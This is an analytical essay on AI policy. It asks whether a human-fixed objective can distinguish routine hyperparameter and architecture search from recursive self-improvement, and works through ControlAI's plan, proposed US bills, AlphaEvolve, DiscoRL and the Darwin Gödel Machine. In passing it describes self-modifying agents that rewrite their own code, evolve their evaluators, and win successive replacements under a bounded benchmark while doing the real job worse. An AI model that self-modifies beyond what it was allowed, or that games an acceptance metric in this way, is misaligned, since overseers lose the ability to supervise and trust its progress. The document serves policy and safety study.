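# Does an externally fixed objective separate ordinary machine learning search from AI self-improvement?

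## Why a ban on AI improving AI needs an exemption for automated search

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some lawmakers and campaign groups want to ban it. But machine learning engineers have for years used software to improve AI models, mostly in routine ways. For example, a script might try a few dozen settings overnight and keep the ones that gave the fewest errors. A ban broad enough to cover recursive self-improvement could easily cover this kind of automated search too, so anyone who drafts one has to decide how to distinguish the two. One possible test is whether people fixed the objective, meaning the quantity that a search or training process tries to improve, from outside the process. On this view, if they did, the software is a tool, however much of the work it does.

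### Software that already improves AI

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters. A training algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The algorithm does not change other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Hyperparameters matter a good deal, and because nobody can reliably calculate the best values, people search for them.

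Hyperparameter search is automated trial and error over settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update). An engineer with a model that predicts tomorrow's rainfall might list three values for each, have a script train all nine combinations, and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, which she held back from training. Engineers call a run like this a sweep. More generally, a search process is any procedure that proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones.

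Neural architecture search applies the same pattern to a network's layers and the connections between them. A phone maker might use it to find an accurate image classifier that responds within 20 milliseconds on the phone's chip. AutoML (automated machine learning) automates most of the job, from preparing the data to choosing and tuning a model. A hospital analyst can upload a spreadsheet of past admissions, name the column to predict and get back a working model. Meta-learning optimizes the learning procedure itself. A robotics lab might train a network on hundreds of small grasping tasks so that it can then learn a new one from a handful of demonstrations.

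In recursive self-improvement, a language model might devise a better training algorithm, which its developer uses to train a successor that then searches for the next improvement. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very inclusively. It covers everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and it includes both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. This breadth is sensible for studying growth rates but would make a prohibition unworkable, because the lower end of Ord's range is more or less what AI companies already do routinely.

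People worry about a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the classic version, in which AI designs better software, the software makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI designs better software again. Its list of software includes training algorithms, which some meta-learning research also tries to improve, so a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. A sweep on the rainfall model doesn't create a loop, because the model plays no part in the next sweep, but if the same sweep is run on a language model that writes its developer's training code, the result may well feed into the next round.

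In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, describe AI self-improvement as a goal that currently excites their field and is "fraught with danger". They would rather see AI systems get better at doing AI research with people. A rule that allowed this alternative would have to permit a lot of AI involvement in improving AI.

### *A Narrow Path* and its two attempts at a border

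ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, faced this drafting problem early, in its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The condition is meant to keep feedback loops of AI improvement slow enough for humans to supervise, and to stop a determined actor from using AI to get around the plan's other limits.

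Read literally, the condition would forbid an AI assistant from fixing a typo in training code. ControlAI therefore specified that AIs may not have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Under this wording, a programmer may still let GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, correct typos or write trivial functions. The condition still forbids using a language model to train itself by optimising its parameters.

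A critic writing in October 2024 tested the qualifier "major" on a hyperparameter search function. An AI assistant can write one very quickly, and the critic thought it obviously too trivial for the ban to cover. Yet running that function is how a team gets a better model. A ten-line sweep can matter more than a long stretch of careful engineering, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of improvement. The critic also raised the problem of speed. Many programmers now edit functions drafted by an assistant, which they could have written themselves more slowly, and they can't tell from the word "major" how much faster is too much. AI companies would have a strong incentive to push on such a vague boundary. The critic expected it to end up either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful.

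The critic proposed, as a "semi-weakly held" view, dropping the condition and building safety plans around control evaluations, which test whether a developer could contain a model that was working against it. Without a ban, there would be no exemption to draft. Whether dropping the ban is acceptable depends mostly on how likely a runaway loop seems, which the critic called fairly controversial. The complaint about the wording doesn't depend on that likelihood, because even someone who takes the loop very seriously needs to know whether the ban allows the sweep.

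ControlAI's second device is more precise. Its detailed policy covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. In an online discussion of the plan, one proponent argued that this limit makes the policy much less burdensome, since it affects a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most innocuous software alone. A commenter objected that the policy would still be onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today run on parameters found by gradient descent, the standard error-reducing training method.

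The disagreement seems to come partly from counting different things, since found systems are a small share of the world's software but a very large share of the AI anyone would want as a research assistant. The device does settle the simplest case, though, where an engineer wants to run a script that trains nine rainfall models. The engineer may run it because the script is hand-written code and so isn't a found system, even though each of the nine models is one.

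The relief doesn't extend much further. Many tuning tools use mathematical optimisation to fit a small statistical model to the results so far, then use that model to guess which settings to try next. Some kinds of neural architecture search train one network to propose designs for another. Both are common, and a strict inspector would have to treat both as found systems that improve found systems. But a hand-written evolutionary program could rewrite training algorithms for months on a warehouse full of chips and fall outside the definition, because a person wrote it. An inspector can therefore learn little about whether a tool belongs to a loop from how it was made. The wording was still causing problems in June 2025, when an entrant in a policy hackathon set out to find weaknesses in the plan and began by correcting vague definitions, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

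### Objectives enter the drafting

Members of the US Congress have since raised a different property, whether a system sets its own goals. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the government work with frontier AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop traits such as ambition and self-preservation, or otherwise establish "their own goals and objectives". The text is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, so nobody has had to apply its wording to a particular case.

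Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced something with more force in September 2026. His Human Control Over AI Act would impose a ban, and the bill would also bring criminal penalties for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The first accounts of it rest on a CNBC interview and a summary that Khanna gave the broadcaster, and they differ by one word:

- Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, writes that the ban would cover any model that recursively self-improves, *or* any that by itself alters its "core objectives", its containment or the controls for shutting it down. Stan adds that her outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill.
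- Common Dreams describes a ban on recursive AI "capable of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input" (the italics are added).

Suppose an AI agent repeatedly rewrites its own training code to raise its score on a benchmark that its developer chose. Under the account that uses "or", the agent is illegal, because recursive self-improvement is an offence by itself. Under the account that uses "and", the agent is arguably legal, because its objective hasn't changed. The "and" version therefore contains an exemption for systems with fixed objectives. A journalist's choice of conjunction is weak evidence of what the law will say, but the difference between the accounts shows that the eventual statutory text has to settle whether such systems are exempt.

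Khanna's other descriptions don't settle the question. On NBC the day before the announcement, he defined the technology as "AI that can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He was discussing a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. That bill sets its limits by computing power, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, and by capability, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Taken literally, "AI that can train itself" is too broad and too vague. Training algorithms already adjust a neural network's parameters without anyone doing it by hand. Khanna plainly meant something more, since he added that nobody can build such a system yet, whereas hyperparameter sweeps run every day. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna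 urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that in December he called for a global pause on recursive self-improvement, which he explained simply as self-improving AI.

Loose wording does less harm in a law that only gathers information than in a ban. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". It would also let evaluators request developers' own figures on AI-driven development, including work that no human reviewed. If those figures included a few sweeps by mistake, they would be slightly less accurate. Under a ban, the same mistake could halt legitimate work. Even a delay needs a trigger. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their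 successors, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The fixed-objective test

The simplest version of the exemption would exempt a search from a ban on AI self-improvement if humans fixed its objective from outside, meaning that nothing in the search can alter the objective while the search runs. We will call this the fixed-objective test.

The best reason for the exemption is that a sweep which minimises a given validation error does not set its own objective. The rainfall engineer chose the quantity to minimise, say the average error in millimetres on last year's weather. Her script may return any of the nine combinations, but it cannot switch to predicting wind or rank the models by how many chips they use. The model it returns is the one that scored best on her measure, and she can repeat the measurement herself.

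The phone maker's classifier and the hospital analyst's spreadsheet pass the test because their objectives were fixed from outside. The robotics lab passes for the same reason, provided that it chose the score on new tasks. The result doesn't depend on whether the tuning tool contains a fitted statistical model, so the test can deal with the cases that "found systems" handled badly. By contrast, if a system builds its successor and also decides what counts as a better successor, its developers would have trouble telling progress from drift, because the standard could have changed along with the system.

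An externally fixed objective is also a practical test. An inspector can often read a sweep's objective in its configuration file before the run begins, and doesn't have to judge whether a contribution is major or trivial.

The argument so far is easiest to accept when each search has one objective, but even the rainfall sweep has two. The training algorithm adjusts parameters to reduce the error on the training data, and the sweep picks settings to reduce the error on the validation data. Search processes form a stack when each one adjusts something in the process below it, and every level of the stack has its own objective. Suppose the engineer makes a small change to her script so that the sweep also varies how heavily the training error penalises a missed storm. Software then selects the training algorithm's objective, and humans fix only the sweep's objective, the validation error. The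 reported Khanna ban refers to "core objectives", which presupposes that someone can pick out the core one, but it is unclear which objective in a stack humans have to fix for the search to count as a tool.

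## How objectives nest inside one another

The modified rainfall sweep is an example of what mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. An outer search picks a value, an inner search runs using that value, and the outer search's score depends on the inner search's result.

### The formula for two levels and for more

Write x for the variable that the outer search controls and y for the one that the inner search controls. The inner search has a loss f(x, y), meaning a score where lower is better, and the outer search has a loss of its own, F(x, y). The bilevel problem is then:

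> Choose x to minimise F(x, ŷ(x)), where ŷ(x) is the y that minimises f(x, y).

For the rainfall model, x is the penalty for a missed storm, y is the model's parameters, f is the training error with the penalty included, and F is the validation error. The sweep can only set the penalty and score the model after training, so it can't change the parameters directly.

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) gives an early deep-learning example, in which one neural network trains another. The trained network's final parameters depend on the trainer's parameters, and gradient descent improves the trainer. The researchers' first outer loss depended only on the final result, which gave the trainer information only from the last step, so they switched to one that can also include results from earlier steps. People therefore wrote the outer loss, but partly to suit the search.

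Some outer variables change the inner objective and others don't, even though an engineer might list both kinds in the same configuration file. The storm penalty changes it because the penalty appears in f, so each value gives the training algorithm a different quantity to minimise. The learning rate doesn't appear in f, so a sweep over learning rates keeps the training objective the same. In practice, the learning rate affects the result only because training stops early or settles somewhere other than the exact minimum.

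For n levels, number them from 1 at the bottom to n at the top, and give level k a variable xₖ and a loss Lₖ, which may depend on any of the variables:

- Level 1 chooses x₁ to minimise L₁, with x₂ to xₙ held at their current values.
- Level k chooses xₖ to minimise Lₖ, with the variables above it held at their current values and every variable below it replaced by that level's best response.
- Level n chooses xₙ to minimise Lₙ, with every other variable replaced by a best response.

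No level sits above level n, so Lₙ has to come from outside the stack. Real systems only approximate this structure, because optimization at each level usually stops before reaching the true minimum, and some systems update several levels at once.

### A worked example with three levels

Take a model with a single weight, w. Training minimises

> (w − 2)² + λw²

The first term is smallest at w = 2 and the second at w = 0, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative, 2(w − 2) + 2λw, to zero gives w = 2/(1 + λ).

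A validation search picks λ to minimise (w − v)², where v is the target for w. The search reaches the minimum, where w equals v, exactly when λ = 2/v − 1. The target depends on another number, a, with v = 1 + 0.5a.

An outer search picks a to minimise (w − 1.25)². The validation search always brings w to v, so the outer search needs 1 + 0.5a = 1.25, which gives a = 0.5. Then λ = 2/1.25 − 1 = 0.6, and w = 2/1.6 = 1.25. Here are three values that the outer search might try:

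| a | Target v | λ | What training minimises | w | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (w − 2)² + w² | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | (w − 2)² + 0.6w² | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | (w − 2)² + 0.33w² | 1.5 | 0.0625 |

The validation search set the training objective by choosing λ. The outer search set the validation search's objective by choosing a, which determines the target. Only the outer search's objective, which includes the value 1.25, was given. If someone changes the 1.25 to 1.6 and reruns the stack, a becomes 1.2, λ becomes 0.25, and training minimises a different formula, even though nobody has edited the training code.

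λ stays at 0.6 throughout the final training run, and nothing in training can alter it, so someone who inspected only that run would see nothing unusual. But another search, outside the training process, fixed the objective.

Besides the 1.25, though, people also wrote the 2 in the training loss, the form of the penalty and the rule that links v to a. They wrote each of the lower two objectives as a template with one blank for software to fill. Real systems differ a lot in how much is left blank, and the easiest way to see this is to ask what varies in each one, what scores it and who wrote the score.

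### A random sweep and a learned controller

A random hyperparameter sweep draws each setting at random from a range. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) shows a small one inside a program that looks for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. The program's starting version drew the learning rate from between 0.05 and 0.3 and the size of the initial values from between 0.2 and 1.5. The researchers supplied both ranges and the score, which was determined by the fewest multiplications achieved. Neither setting appears in the loss that training minimised, so at this stage people had written every objective in the program.

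Architecture search has more to vary. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) built a small neural network, the controller, that designs image classifiers one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. The system then trains each design for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and measures its accuracy on another 5,000. Reinforcement learning makes the controller more likely to produce designs like the accurate ones.

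The controller's reward was the best validation accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing keeps the ranking of designs the same but widens the gaps near the top, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become about 0.73 and 0.86. Zoph and Le chose the cube and the validation images, and they scheduled the designs to grow by two layers every 1,600 samples. The controller chose the rest of the architecture but could not change how its own reward or the classifiers' training loss was defined.

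After the controller had tried 12,800 designs, Zoph and Le took the best one and ran a small grid search over its learning rate, weight decay and two other settings. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it plays the same role as λ in the worked example. This routine grid search was therefore the only step in which software chose part of a training objective, even though the learned controller looks much more like AI designing AI.

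The finished classifier got 3.65% of test images wrong, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier model of a similar design. The project trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that it ran for two weeks and credits it with reviving the field.

### DiscoRL and learned targets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The agent needs a rule for turning experience into parameter updates. Researchers have traditionally worked out these rules by hand, according to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to automate the work. Under a typical rule, the agent predicts how much reward will follow from its current situation, then corrects the prediction as the reward comes in.

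*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that learns the rule instead. A neural network called the meta-network takes in an agent's experience and outputs targets, and training moves the agent's behaviour and predictions towards them. As Lehman (2025) describes in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, a population of agents learns under the current meta-network, a meta-learning algorithm uses their collective experience to improve the meta-network, and the process repeats.

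At the lowest level, the agent's parameters vary and are scored by how closely the agent matches its targets, which no person wrote. One level up, the meta-network's parameters vary and are scored by the reward that the agents go on to collect. In an Atari game, that reward comes from the points on the screen, which the game's programmers devised decades ago for human players.

In the worked example, the validation search filled in one coefficient of a formula that a person had written. DiscoRL's meta-network supplies the targets themselves, and some of the predictions had no assigned meaning when the search began. Oh and colleagues had to investigate these predictions afterwards, and found that they signal events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices will be. Before training, a reviewer would have found very little of the agent's objective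 written down.

*Paper Notes* (2026), one reader's summary of the article, reports that Disco57, one of the discovered rules, scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark. This score is an interquartile mean (an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results), and it is higher than those of earlier hand-designed rules. Disco57 also worked on three benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still. Lehman likewise notes that performance rose with the number of environments. The researchers didn't write the targets, but they kept some control over the result by choosing the environments. The outer score depends on that choice, so they changed the outermost metric each time they added environments.

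### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses large language models to improve programs. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function, *evaluate*, that returns one or more scores. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps promising versions for further editing. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

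The matrix program is a close real-world counterpart to the worked example. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers that describe a candidate multiplication method to reduce a loss. The random sweep picks the settings for gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve edits the code for both. The evaluator rounds the numbers to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate solution can't pass as exact, and then counts how many multiplications the method needs.

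In 15 successful edits, AlphaEvolve rewrote the loss, adding a term that pushes entries towards whole and half numbers and another that penalises large values. It also expanded the sweep from two settings to thirteen, including the weights on both added terms. The large-value penalty has the same form as λw², and the sweep draws its weight from between 0 and 0.01. So a language model introduced the penalty and set the range for its weight, the sweep picked the weight, and gradient descent minimised the total loss. The researchers had written a simpler loss to start from, and the evaluator's objective was the only one of theirs that the process couldn't edit.

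The evolved programs found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49. Novikov and colleagues also limited AlphaEvolve to changing the loss function, and it did worse than when it could change the rest of the program too.

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the models it runs on. Training Gemini involves many large matrix multiplications, and the software splits each one into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes. Each candidate rule was scored by the software's running time on real chips, using input shapes collected from the software's users. Half of the shapes were held back to check that the rule worked generally. The new rule made the software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A scheduling rule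 from an early version of AlphaEvolve also recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

These are the company's own figures, and its accounts of the labour saved differ slightly. Novikov and colleagues write that the tile search replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind (2025) put it at weeks in the announcement. The search had a plainly human objective, to reduce running time on a chip, and its result fed back into the model that was doing the searching. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They describe training the next base models on AlphaEvolve's improved results as a natural next step that would probably improve AlphaEvolve too.

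The score's authorship is less clear than the diagram implies. Users can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to code, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grades to the other scores. A person then names the quality, but a model decides how much of it each program has. The database also applies its own standard when it decides which programs to keep, balancing the evaluator's score against diversity in features such as program length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

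The evaluator also changes between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. They would run it, then revise the specification in response to the results. The metric was fixed during each run but changed repeatedly over the whole project, and the person revising it acted rather like one more level.

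Many more people can now write such metrics. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to businesses to use on their own problems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve edits whatever program the user gives it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the program being revised also makes the revisions. That program is a coding agent, which here means a language model plus ordinary code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The model stays frozen and only the code around it changes.

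The system begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration it picks a parent from the archive. The parent analyses the logs from its own benchmark tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The gain on Polyglot looked bigger during the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, because the system used a sample of 50 tasks, and picking a winner on a small sample tends to overstate its score. But the improvements carried over to a model that the search hadn't used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench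 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Self-modification itself seems to have contributed. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits and never benefited from them, progress came early and then slowed.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's code varies, and its score is the share of benchmark tasks it solves. The benchmarks' creators defined that score. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule for picking parents, which favours agents with high scores and few offspring, and the agents cannot change this rule or the archive. Humans therefore fixed the system's objective from outside, although Zhang and colleagues present the system as a step towards recursive self-improvement.

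The run produced objectives below the benchmark score that no person wrote. When a parent proposes a feature, the proposal becomes the problem statement for its next coding session, so the agent sets its own short-term goal. One improvement the system found was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. This is itself a search process, so the system added a level to the stack during the run, with an evaluator it had set up for itself.

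The design assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent which does better on coding benchmarks will also be better at modifying itself. Later work has looked for a more direct measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a metric defined over a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Its human designers chose this metric too. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agents, which would free the process from any single objective and bring it closer to systems with no explicit outer score.

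### Optimisers stacked on optimisers

A tall stack of optimizers can have a single objective. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built stacks of up to 50 levels in which every level has the same objective.

Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight w by a step size α times the slope of the loss f, and a person picks α. Chandra and colleagues let gradient descent adjust α as well, using a second step size κ:

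> new α = α − κ × (slope of f with respect to α)
>
> new w = w − new α × (slope of f with respect to w)

For the simplest optimiser, the slope with respect to α is the negative product of the last two gradients. α therefore grows if those gradients point the same way and shrinks if they point in opposite directions. Someone still has to choose κ, but a further optimiser can adjust it, another can adjust that optimiser's step size, and so on.

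They tested the idea by training a small network for a single pass through MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network classified 77.48% of test digits correctly with α fixed at 0.01, and 88.35% when an added optimiser adjusted α from that starting value. Each added level made stacks roughly ten times less sensitive to the initial step size, until the benefit levelled off at five or six levels. They built the 50-level stacks only to measure computing time, which grew in proportion to height.

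A tall stack can recover from a starting step that is far too small, but every stack did badly with starting steps above 100. The experiments are also tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about large models.

A person still has to supply the step size at the top of the chain of optimisers. In the published code, the chain ends in a component that "sits on top of a stack, and does not affect what lies below". With enough levels beneath it, the top step size can vary over a wide range with little effect on the result, so a person's choice of it is weak evidence of how much control they have. A person also chose the loss f, but that choice matters more because every level follows the slope of f, and a different loss would lead the whole stack to a different result.

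## The argument that some fixed objective can always be found

The fixed-objective test doesn't specify which objective in a stack humans have to fix. A developer can therefore point to the top of the stack, where a person will nearly always have written something. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Every stack that anyone builds has a finite number of levels.
2. A finite stack has a top level, and nothing in the stack set that level's measure. (If some process had set it, that process would be a higher level.)
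3. If nothing in the stack set the top measure, a human chose it.
4. So every stack contains an objective that humans fixed from outside.
5. So "has an externally fixed objective" is true of every stack, and an exemption for searches that have one exempts all of them.

Premise 1 is a fact about computers. Every tower of optimisers that Chandra and colleagues ran had a last level, although they write of tuning optimisers with further optimisers "ad infinitum". Premise 2 is close to a definition. *Recursivism* (2026), a paper on art theory, makes nearly the same claim about existing systems: an evaluation function may evolve, but only under some higher function that stays fixed. It counts even natural evolution as an example, since evolution reshapes organisms under an unchanging principle of selection. Nobody chose that principle, which suggests a weakness in premise 3, because a top measure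 might come from another AI system or from no one in particular. But premise 3 does seem to hold for the systems described so far, and granting it is enough to create a problem for the test.

The trouble with this regress is that it quickly ends at an objective a human chose. A company that set an AI to redesign its own successors, with nobody checking the work, would still begin by giving it a benchmark to beat. Because a human chose that benchmark, the company would pass the test on the same grounds as the rainfall engineer with her nine models.

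Parts of this argument are already in print. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) observes that meta-learning usually "creates a dependency on human engineering on the meta-level", and treats that as a limitation to overcome. Luo, Bai and colleagues come closest to the conclusion in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), where they hold that recursion depends on which component changes with the history of revisions, "not whether some outer recipe stays fixed". But they are defining a research term and don't discuss what their definition means for an exemption from a ban.

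A version of the fixed-objective test appears in the literature. According to *ReSI* (2026), recent surveys separate bounded self-refinement against a fixed, external evaluator from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also modifies "the criteria or machinery of improvement". Because of the "or", a system that repeatedly rebuilds its machinery but never changes its criteria would count as recursive self-improvement under the surveys' wording. The fixed-objective test, however, would class it as ordinary search.

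### Some level, every level, or a named level

The conclusion follows only if one fixed objective is enough. There are three ways to fill in what the test leaves out:

- **Some level.** Humans fixed the objective of at least one level.
- **Every level.** Humans fixed the objectives of all the levels.
- **A named level.** Humans fixed the objective of level k, and the rule says what k is.

In the worked example with three levels, an outer search sets the target for a validation search, which sets the penalty weight λ in the training loss. In one smaller stack used for comparison, a person sets the target at 1.25 and a sweep varies only λ. In a second, a person also sets λ, and the sweep varies only the learning rate.

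| Stack | Some level | Every level | Level 1 (training) | Level 2 (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over the learning rate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sweep over λ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Three-level example | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The "some level" column contains only passes, and if the premises are true, no further row could change that.

Requiring humans to fix the objective at every level is too strict. The sweep over λ doesn't meet this requirement because λ is part of the training loss, yet tuning a regularisation weight like λ is very routine machine learning. In Zoph and Le's architecture search, the learned controller would meet the requirement, but the final grid search would not, because it included weight decay.

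The verdict can even depend on how somebody writes the code. With step size α, one step of gradient descent on (w − 2)² + λw² gives

> new w = w − 2α(w − 2) − 2αλw = (1 − 2αλ)w − 2α(w − 2)

An engineer could instead leave the penalty out of the loss and have the update rule multiply w by (1 − 2αλ) at each step. The sweep would then vary this shrink factor, and the training loss would be (w − 2)² in every run. The weights would be the same as before at every step, but a stack that previously failed would now pass.

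Naming a level k does separate some stacks from others. At level 1 the line falls between the two sweeps, and at level 2 it falls between the sweeps and the three-level example. So the choice of k decides whether a sweep over a regularisation weight counts as a tool, and a rule that omits k leaves that decision to whoever applies it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar requirement for discussions of autonomous recursive self-improvement: "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified". Naming k isn't enough to make a good rule, because the three-level example fails at level 2 even though it is arithmetic on a single weight, which nobody wants to ban.

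### Four places to fix the objective

The training loss is the lowest-level candidate for the fixed objective. Luo and colleagues' example of a robot arm that keeps dropping things shows why someone might choose it. Reinforcement learning under a fixed penalty for slips improves the arm's grip. A search that revises the penalty changes how the arm learns, which no amount of further grip training would do. The distinction is real, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. Luo and colleagues class reward searches and AutoML as methods that improve a learning procedure, which they don't consider recursion. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its language model frozen, so its loop has no training loss to alter. A ban on changing the training loss would therefore stop the rainfall engineer from tuning her storm penalty but allow the Darwin Gödel Machine to run.

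**The metric that ranks candidates** is a better place to require a fixed objective. This metric is the validation error for a sweep, the user's evaluator for AlphaEvolve, and the benchmark score for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and all three meet the requirement. A rule at this level would catch systems that change how they compare candidates, such as the one in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), which evolves its evaluators alongside its agents. The post argues that evaluation should improve automatically to keep up with the system being evaluated. The argument has some merit, because a benchmark can't distinguish between two agents once both solve all of it. Banning such changes would therefore leave developers to use outdated metrics or replace them by hand, which may be acceptable.

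It is also unclear whether humans fixed the ranking metric in Self-Rewarding Language Models. As Luo and colleagues describe the method, a model judges its own outputs and then trains on the results. The judging prompt stays the same, but the model doing the judging changes with every round of training. Whether the metric is fixed depends on whether "metric" means the prompt or the model that gives the scores.

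**The rule that accepts a changed system as a replacement** is closer to what a ban would target, since a loop can't close unless the improved version takes over. In a sweep, this rule is the same as the ranking metric, because both select the system with the lowest error. The two differ in systems that stay in service. *CARE* (2026) describes a loop that retrains a company's customer-service agent on its own failures. Software builds a simulated test from the company's current operating procedures and then freezes it, so the standard can't change while a candidate is being tested. A person approves each candidate before it replaces the current agent.

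Humans wrote the procedures behind CARE's acceptance rule, and software turned them into a test. The test doesn't change during an evaluation, but business owners revise the procedures on their own schedule. Repairs prompted by the loop's diagnosis of failures also change the procedures, so the loop has some influence on the next test, partly through the people who make the repairs. The acceptance rule is fixed during one evaluation but probably not over a year, so a legal rule at this level has to specify a period.

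Fixing the acceptance rule also guarantees less than one might hope. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an agent that repeatedly replaces itself, judged by a benchmark with a time limit. The bounded score counts the tasks that the agent solves within the limit, and the true score counts those it would solve eventually. Suppose there are ten tasks:

- The original agent solves four quickly and six slowly, for a bounded score of 4 and a true score of 10.
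- Its successor solves five quickly and four slowly, scoring 5 and 9.
- The next solves six quickly and two slowly, scoring 6 and 8.

Each replacement wins under a rule that never changed but does the job worse, and this can happen even if no agent cheats. The paper suggests occasionally rerunning the benchmark with a larger time budget so that the slow solutions show up again. That helps, but it requires someone to set another measure.

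**The project's stated purpose** is the highest-level candidate for the fixed objective, and if we use it, every project passes the test again. The rainfall engineer wants better forecasts, an AI company may want the most capable model it can build, and in both cases a human stated the purpose. A rule could exempt only projects that aim at something other than better AI, but it would then separate projects by the content of their purpose, and whether humans fixed that purpose would be irrelevant. Content is also an unreliable guide. AlphaEvolve's search for better tile sizes aimed to cut running time on a chip, and it sped up the training of the model behind AlphaEvolve.

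*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes agents that set some of their own goals under a fixed purpose. Their goals have five layers: an immutable safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement objective that the agent derives from experience, and the current task. Lower layers may narrow the higher ones but not override them. An agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own if the subgoal stays within the approved bounds, adds no permissions, is reversible and meets a few other conditions. The paper describes these agents as recursively self-improving, yet they would all pass a test for a fixed objective at the level of purpose, because the design fixes their purpose.

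### Adding and removing levels

A rule can't just identify a level by number, as in "humans must fix the objective of level 2", because developers can change the number of levels without changing what the software finds.

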